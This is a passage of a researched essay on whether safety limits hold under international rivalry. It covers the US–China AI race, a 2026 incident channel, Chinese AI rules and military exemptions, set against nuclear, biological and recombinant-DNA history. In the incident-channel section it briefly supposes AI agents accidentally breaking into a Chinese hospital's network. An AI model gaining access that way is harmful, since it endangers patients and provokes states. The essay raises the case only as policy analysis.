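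The reason is harder to establish. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, and the Pentagon's "speed wins" policy rests on a similar fear of falling behind. But Trump has also opposed regulation for reasons that don't depend on China, including growth and investment. If he believed that China did not want to slow down either, rivalry gave him a reason not to slow down first, but no reason to avoid proposing that both countries slow down together.

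### What the Chinese military buys

American arguments about the AI race often treat China as a single actor, with companies that do whatever the army wants. The best public evidence on whether they do comes from procurement notices, in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises for suppliers or names the winners of contracts. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied thousands of these notices.

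In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly in line with estimates of US military spending on AI at the time. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded since 2010. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of CSET, examined 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. The leading individual suppliers were state-owned defence groups and research institutes with old military ties, but nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won more than one contract were companies that reported no state ownership.

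Civilian companies therefore matter to the PLA, as they do to the Pentagon. Some of the military demand is for frontier models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a military unit can run its models without asking the company. This means a tender that names DeepSeek is not evidence that the company took part.

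Public notices leave out classified work, and a tender describes what a unit wants, which may differ from what it has. Researchers also have to decide what counts as AI, and many of these contracts cover uses such as image recognition that have little to do with frontier models. The studies show that the PLA is serious about buying AI, but they are poor evidence that it has outpaced the United States or pushed Chinese developers to weaken their safeguards. No Chinese developer seems to have publicly refused military terms as Anthropic did, but a Chinese company would have much more to fear from refusing.

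### Chinese safety rules

International rivalry does not make limits impossible, since China regulated chatbots before the United States did. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content, and the more influential services must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material.

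The Chinese government clearly does not think that every restriction on its companies helps the United States. But many of its AI rules are about political control, and a model that avoids criticising the Communist Party is not necessarily safer in other ways. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that an organisation develops or uses without offering them to the public, which covers most research. Chinese officials seem fairly comfortable restricting what citizens and companies do with AI, but China has published no comparable rules for the PLA.

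Chinese companies do discuss more serious dangers. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the developer MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), alongside researchers from Chinese institutes and the University of Cambridge. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping a way to shut systems down. These measures resemble those in American developers' safety frameworks. The report expressly excludes military AI, though it describes this as an important part of the subject.

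### Is there a race?

Some researchers think Americans have largely imagined the race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-leads the World Internet Conference project, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was driving to build superintelligence first. Chinese policy has put more emphasis on using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Roussel and colleagues also cite work by Leonard Dung, one of their co-authors, and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum that questions whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage, which is the main reason for cutting corners.

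Others argue that what Beijing calls its programme doesn't matter if Chinese developers are close behind. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited this to argue that a one-sided American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify as part of the two countries' wider competition.

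Both views can be partly right. Chinese developers are competing hard, but competing to sell cloud services is different from racing for military dominance, and Wu has a reason to impress shareholders. The argument that limits hand a rival an advantage is strongest against a long halt by one country. It is much weaker against measures that barely slow development, such as guarding model weights, which also protects them from Chinese theft. It also doesn't count against a limit that takes effect only if China accepts one too, provided that each side can check that the other is complying.

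American officials also rarely discuss how they would use a lead in AI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can use its lead to take precautions without losing the race. If the United States is really several months ahead, it could spend some of that time on testing. A government loses this safety benefit if it responds to every lead by trying to extend it.

### Military exemptions in law

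The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious AI law, but it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. If someone later uses such a system for civilian work, the Act applies to that use. If a developer sells a general-purpose model to both businesses and an army, the Act's rules for model developers probably still apply. The Act may therefore require a developer to assess a model's dangers without restricting how a European army uses the model.

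The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes matters relating to national defence. Parties to the treaty also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

The reasons for these exemptions mostly predate the AI race. The Council of Europe's founding statute has excluded national defence from its work since 1949. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act already exempted military systems in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. Rivalry may still help explain why European governments have not written separate binding rules for their armies.

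A summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, is better evidence. Reuters reported in February 2026 that only 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles on responsible use, and that neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. Strained relations between the United States and Europe may also have kept some countries from signing, so rivalry with China was probably not the only obstacle.

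### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks produced little. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not binding and neither side could verify the other's compliance, but two rivals had accepted a limit on military AI, at least in words. Agreement was probably easier because neither wanted to let AI make that decision.

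The next result came at the September 2026 summit between the United States and China. After talks in New York on September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Five days later the two governments announced a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

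ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts. The dialogue is called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one, although the White House had said that the two leaders agreed to use Trump's term. The texts are otherwise nearly identical, and neither commits anyone to slow down, test a model or give up a weapon.

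An incident channel is well suited to a security dilemma because it doesn't require either state to restrain itself. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a quick message could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country was a likely trigger for an alert. Both governments would benefit from such a message even if they were hostile to each other, and perhaps more if they were very hostile.

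A more ambitious bargain is possible in theory. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. But it would require the United States to share technical knowledge with China, which Trump has ruled out. McGuire thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

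The next talks were due in November. By November 17 they had not taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need to require their own developers to report serious incidents. No US federal law requires this, so for now Washington might have to learn of an incident from the company responsible, from California's emergency services office, or from Beijing.

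## Did safety limits hold in nuclear technology?

Some limits on nuclear technology have lasted for decades. Most applied to civilian companies or to countries without the bomb, or aimed to prevent accidents, which commanders also wanted to avoid. None of the early attempts at control stopped the leading powers from building weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) warn in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the comparison with AI is imperfect, partly because states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead AI development.

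### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power plant or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted scientists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what happened from private letters and interviews.

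Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work. Szilard later recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had proposed stopping publication if fission turned out to release neutrons. In Weart's summary of the letter, Szilard wrote more vaguely that perhaps someone should take steps and that a cable might follow. For weeks no cable came, and in March the French published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

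Szilard also met resistance in the United States. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered his first proposal with "Nuts!" and gave way only because he thought the majority should decide. Henry Smyth's official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, wrongly suggests that Fermi was one of the campaigners. By early April Szilard's group had won over prominent British physicists, a rival laboratory in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal, but Joliot-Curie refused.

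He had several reasons. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. If a rival published first, his team might lose the money it needed for research on nuclear power. He also thought that a bomb was many years away and that people already knew one was possible. He was largely right about the second point, since *Nuclear Fission* (1986) describes the possibility of such a bomb as common knowledge in 1939. Szilard, who had no job, had less to lose from a delay in publishing than the established laboratory he was asking to wait.

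On April 22 the French published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began to support uranium research.

A second attempt to keep fission research out of journals succeeded a year later. The US government's uranium committee had done almost nothing about secrecy, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him every paper on fission. His committee held back the sensitive ones and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks, Breit controlled the publication of all American fission research. His scheme was much like Szilard's, but the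 war had changed physicists' minds, and Breit could speak for a committee of the National Research Council.

Physicists held back at least two important results that spring. Louis Turner had worked out that a reactor could produce the element later called plutonium, and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured this absorption wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, is more doubtful, because German army officials had heard that very pure carbon would work and judged it too expensive.

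Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from developing nuclear weapons. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs supplied the details. The US government then published Smyth's history of the American bomb project days after Hiroshima, because General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to justify its cost and set limits on what people could discuss. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

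### Two plans for international control

In January 1946 the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, first considered inspection as the main safeguard but soon rejected it. Most of the steps in making reactor fuel are much the same as those in making a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions.

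*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that one uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the plant's operators, check on scientists and perhaps students, and question the host country's honesty every day. The report argued that capable people were unlikely to want such a dreary job. It also predicted that each country would suspect its rivals of cheating and start a secret programme in case they were.

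The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should run all dangerous nuclear work itself, including uranium mines and enrichment plants. Countries could keep safer work, such as most research, under licence. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would not have to work out its purpose, because the plant itself would break the rules. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that nobody gained too much by seizing the local one. One weak point was "denaturing", a way of treating reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticised it almost at once, and it has never worked as hoped.

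President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch changed the proposal and presented it in *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own proposal.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | the Authority, including all mines | the Authority, with more room for private mining | national governments |
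| Punishment | none specified | swift, with no veto | under each country's own laws, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | phased transfer, final use unclear | given up once controls work | destroyed within three months |

The two governments disagreed most about who should go first. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, while the United States would keep its bombs until the whole system was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan required it to give up both immediately. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Gromyko instead wanted a ban on nuclear weapons to take effect before anyone considered how to enforce it.

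Baruch spent much of his effort on sanctions. He insisted that no great power should be able to veto its own punishment. Acheson and Wallace both thought this was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and the other countries could go to war without a vote.

The Soviet position on inspection shifted. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables from Stalin's personal files. A scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On November 9 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway does not read this as evidence that Stalin wanted a deal, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb.

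In December the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could go no further. (Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council itself, but the Council had only 11 members at the time.)

Historians have offered several explanations for the failure of international control. One is that monitoring intrusive enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to spying and attack. Another is that neither side wanted to succeed. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years, and the US military opposed international control. A third is muddle and vanity. Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be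 a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and Truman soon regretted appointing him.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure had more than enough causes and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. Stalin's crash programme began seven months before Truman appointed Baruch, which supports their conclusion. But they acknowledge that this is a single case and that the Soviet evidence is thin. Nobody knows how Stalin would have responded to an offer that required less of him at the start. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

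### Explosives and locks inside the arsenal

Safety devices in nuclear weapons did much better, because the weapons' owners also feared accidents. Commanders still had mixed feelings about them. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise, and a device that helps with one requirement can interfere with the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma.

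Crews kept the nuclear cores of early bombs apart from the explosives. Crawford (2023), who writes a newsletter on the history of technology, says the main protection was a vault that had a bank-style door and that nobody could enter alone. In the 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the weapon, which made the weapon quicker to use. A fire or a plane crash could then set off a complete bomb, so the protection had to be built into the bomb too.

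One-point safety deals with part of this problem. In an implosion bomb, a shell of explosive squeezes the core. To squeeze it evenly, the shell must go off at many points almost simultaneously. A bullet or a fire will normally start the explosion at one point, so designers shape the weapon so that a one-point explosion blows the core apart without a significant nuclear yield. Under the American standard adopted in 1968, the chance that such an explosion produces a yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had made one-point safety harder to check, and Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, secretly carried out tiny nuclear experiments to do it.

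One-point safety does not stop the explosive from scattering plutonium, as happened when bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. It also does not help if the weapon's electronics fire all the detonators together. That nearly happened on January 24, 1961, when a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. According to reports published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that collects declassified documents, one bomb's parachute opened and the bomb went through almost all its arming steps, but a single switch still set to "safe" prevented the explosion.

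Military officers resisted some of the safety improvements that engineers proposed for nuclear weapons. William Stevens, a safety official at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of these safety devices, described the arguments in a 2001 history. One device completed the arming circuits only after it sensed something like the acceleration of a launch. Sandia's staff tactlessly called such devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. In 1974 a Sandia vice president warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed acting. Sandia showed officials burned and crushed weapon parts, and some of them took this as an attack on their management.

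Stevens was defending his own laboratory's work, but later events support him. In 1990, after a senator took an interest and the *Washington Post* reported the problem, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney stopped the Air Force from loading one suspect type of missile onto alert bombers in peacetime. Civilians sometimes got safeguards adopted sooner. According to the National Security Archive, they made the Navy spend millions of dollars on preventing a knowledgeable crew member from being able to launch a Polaris missile without authority.

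In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued more broadly that military organisations have goals besides safety, such as readiness, and that people inside them have reason to hide mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, officers at a base in Montana wanted to get the first Minuteman missiles ready sooner, so they improvised a way to launch them from a single control centre, although the system's design required two.

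Permissive action links are coded locks that keep a weapon's arming circuits from working until someone enters the correct code. Early versions were mechanical combination locks, while later ones were electronic and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Unlike one-point safety, which guards against accidents, they guard against unauthorised use. By 1960 the United States had placed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft guarded by a single American sentry. Members of Congress who visited the bases were alarmed. According to declassified documents summarised by OpEdNews, officials also worried that a front-line commander might fire on his own authority if a stronger conventional force overran him.

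President Kennedy ordered code locks for nuclear weapons in NATO countries in June 1962. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a 1963 order that gave the project the highest national priority. Many officers disliked the locks because a code might not arrive in time. But the armed forces also benefited, because the locks made it politically easier to keep the weapons in Europe. The Navy resisted much longer, arguing that a submarine at sea might lose contact with Washington. Its submarine missiles had no comparable lock until the late 1990s.

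According to a popular story, the Air Force defeated the purpose of a similar system. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that commanders had set the missiles' unlocking code to eight zeros. He said crews had to check that nobody had dialled in anything else, and that the missiles got real codes only in 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. The public evidence does not settle the matter. Blair had worked with the equipment, but the denial was official and specific. Even by Blair's account, a launch needed more than one officer.

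### Reactors for submarines and for cities

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this design became dominant largely because the US Navy needed it first. A light-water reactor is compact, so it fits in a submarine. When the Eisenhower administration wanted a civilian plant quickly, engineers knew the Navy's reactor best. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957, was developed from a cancelled project to build a reactor for an aircraft carrier.

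After that, according to Cowan, light water's early lead sustained itself. Engineers learned from each new plant, which made the next one cheaper or more dependable, and power companies preferred to buy what others had already tried. American subsidies and cheap enriched uranium helped sell the design in Europe. Gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors might have turned out better with the same investment, but light water was years ahead by the time anyone could compare them fairly.

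Cowan makes a good case that the Navy gave light water its head start, but a weaker one that the world ended up with an inferior reactor. Other designs did get a chance, and several did badly. Britain spent decades on gas-cooled reactors that suffered long delays, and France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Cowan could reply that France was comparing an immature design with one that the US government had already paid to improve. But compactness also saves money in power plants on land, because a smaller reactor needs less steel and concrete. And Canada successfully kept its heavy-water reactors, so the Navy's choice did not bind everyone.

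The choice mattered for safety because a compact core keeps producing intense heat after it shuts down. That heat is easier to manage in a small submarine reactor than in a power station many times larger, which needs reliable emergency cooling. The cores that melted at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 were in light-water plants.

The first American safety limit on large reactors was distance. In 1950 advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, led by the physicist Edward Teller, proposed an empty zone around each reactor with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A modern plant producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would have needed about 17 miles on every side. Power companies wanted to build near their customers, and the Commission let them use strong containment buildings instead. The companies paid for the buildings, but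 the original limit would have ruled out many of their sites. The containment building at Three Mile Island worked during the 1979 accident.

The Commission was poorly placed to judge such bargains, because a 1954 law required it both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics of nuclear power had wanted this split for years, but the law passed partly because Presidents Nixon and Ford wanted a bigger energy research agency after the oil embargo.

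The split has lasted for more than fifty years, but it never covered weapons. The factories that made bombs went to the research agency and then to the Energy Department, which mostly regulated itself and left several sites badly contaminated. In 1988 Congress created an outside board to oversee the factories, but the board can only make recommendations. Military reactors are also regulated separately. In Executive Order 14299 of May 2025, President Trump told the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by September 2028, with the Army as its regulator.

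### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty left alone

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, succeeded where Baruch had failed, largely because it required much less of the United States and the Soviet Union. Both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, especially West Germany. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they can obtain civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

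Inspectors mainly check that nuclear material is where a government says it is. They weigh and sample it, put seals on containers and install cameras. This is a narrower job than the one Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants thought hopeless, but a government can still evade inspectors by keeping work secret. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War revealed this, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look more widely, but signing it is voluntary.

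President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine had them in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but so are American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

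The treaty did not limit the size of the five recognised arsenals. The world's stockpile grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986, almost all of them American or Soviet. Members may also enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, which can bring them close to a bomb without breaking the rules. Because the treaty forbids nuclear explosives but not other military uses, the standard inspection agreement lets a country withdraw uranium from normal safeguards to fuel a submarine.

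## Did limits on biological and chemical weapons research hold?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required more of the great powers than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, because every member had to give up its weapons. The United States largely complied, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Inspectors have since overseen the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile, although Syria and Russia kept or used weapons they had not declared. Scientists and funding agencies also limited risky civilian research, but those limits were often temporary and depended heavily on government grants.

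### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

The US Army began work on biological weapons during the Second World War and ran large trials over the Pacific in the 1960s. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced all biological warfare and confined the programme to defensive research, such as immunisation. Three months later he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

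Nixon gave up little of military value by renouncing biological weapons. A cloud of germs depends on wind and sunlight, may drift back over the troops who released it, and takes days to make anyone ill, so it cannot stop an attack. The United States could already deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would respond to one with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to kill on a large scale cheaply.

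Defence Secretary Melvin Laird, who had asked for the review, favoured ending the biological weapons programme, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making the weapons. Nixon also had political reasons to end it, since protesters were condemning the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. He was much more cautious about giving up chemical weapons, which act within minutes and which other armies also held, and he renounced only their first use.

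Even this popular order was not fully obeyed. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. A few months later, the head of every federal department and agency certified full compliance with the new convention, but no outsider checked these certifications.

### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins in types or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The text does not expressly ban use, but members later agreed that using a biological weapon would break the treaty, because using one requires having it.

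Because the ban is defined by purpose, it covers germs that nobody has yet discovered or engineered, while still letting laboratories grow anthrax to test a vaccine. But a laboratory testing vaccines may use the same strain and equipment as one designing weapons, so an outsider has to judge why the work is being done. In 1946, Oppenheimer and his colleagues had wanted a system in which nuclear inspectors would not have to make that judgment.

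The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check that members comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the convention by 110 votes to none, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a negotiating history published with the treaty text.

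The Soviet government had long opposed foreign inspectors on its territory, and the Americans did not insist. The United States had already given up the weapons, so a treaty that the Soviet Union might break seemed better than none. This reasoning made sense for American forces, but it gave little indication of whether Soviet generals also thought the weapons were useless.

### Biopreparat

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which made vaccines and medicines and also developed biological weapons. PBS Frontline calls it the civilian part of the Soviet programme, which also had military laboratories. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, later put its staff at about 30,000. Biologists had persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, such as antibiotic-resistant plague.

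The Soviet programme's civilian cover worked because much of it was true. A country needs vaccine factories, and a visitor to one would expect to see fermenters and dangerous bacteria. According to Alibekov, his colleagues assumed that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick and that the Americans were still making them. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

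Western governments learned how large Biopreparat was only when one of its institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit. The visits stopped within a few years, after Russia refused to open its military laboratories.

### How Meselson's team traced the Sverdlovsk outbreak

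One of those military laboratories had caused an anthrax epidemic that killed at least 66 people in April and May 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while US agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon's renunciation, spent years asking to investigate. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, as would be expected if people had eaten infected meat. Meselson and several colleagues found this explanation plausible but wanted more evidence. They were not allowed into the city until 1992.

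The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, relied on a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies, and interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

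The team knew the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were placed in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, including three who lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

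Five patients who were army reservists helped to date the leak. They lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended daytime classes at a base inside the strip, starting on Monday, April 2. Airport weather records showed wind blowing along the strip for most of that day, but in fewer than 2 percent of readings for the rest of April. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after April 2.

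Meselson and colleagues also estimated how much had escaped. At a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, about 2 percent of the workers had caught anthrax. If 8,000 spores would kill half of all people, and susceptibility varies widely, then nine spores would kill 2 percent. Under a standard model of how a plume spreads, people at that distance would inhale nine spores if about 4 billion, weighing a few milligrams, were released. Assuming that anthrax is less deadly raises the estimate 150-fold, to nearly a gram.

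The evidence that the spores came from the military laboratory is very strong, because cases caused by infected meat would not have followed the path of the wind. The study did not establish what the laboratory had been doing. Laboratory officials said they had been improving a vaccine, and a release of less than a gram of spores could have come from a vaccine test as easily as from a weapons plant. The treaty bans activities according to their purpose, so even a fatal leak from a military laboratory did not prove a violation.

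The evidence about purpose came mostly from insiders. Alibekov told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Infection Control Today also attributes the accident to a faulty filter at a plant that produced spores. Alibekov's account is plausible, though he was working elsewhere at the time. His claim that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city is doubtful, because 12,000 to 24,000 people would have caught anthrax if everyone in Sverdlovsk had faced the ceramics factory's attack rate of 1 to 2 percent.

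### Asilomar and the rules for recombinant DNA

While Soviet officials planned to use genetic engineering in weapons, American biologists worried about accidents with it. Recombinant DNA techniques, which join genes from different organisms, became practical in the early 1970s. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a human gut bacterium, but he held off after colleagues objected.

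In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. But only a few laboratories could do this work, the researchers themselves would have been the first at risk, and the delay was meant to be short.

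About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory habits, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets and air pressure that kept germs inside. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

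The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. They had less than four days and wanted an agreement on laboratory safety, and the Biological Weapons Convention was about to come into force. The omission probably made agreement easier. It also meant that the rules would not prevent hostile use, since someone developing a weapon also wants to keep it inside the laboratory. Soviet scientists attended the meeting.

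The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in 1976 and loosened them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. They are still in force as a condition of funding. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy for all biohazards. An NIH comparison (2026) shows that the new rules would also cover natural germs that cause human disease, but would still bind only institutions that take NIH money. A private company that takes none could ignore the rules, although many have followed the current guidelines voluntarily.

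### From bird flu in ferrets to a federal ban

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know which mutations would signal a coming pandemic, and NIH funded the work.

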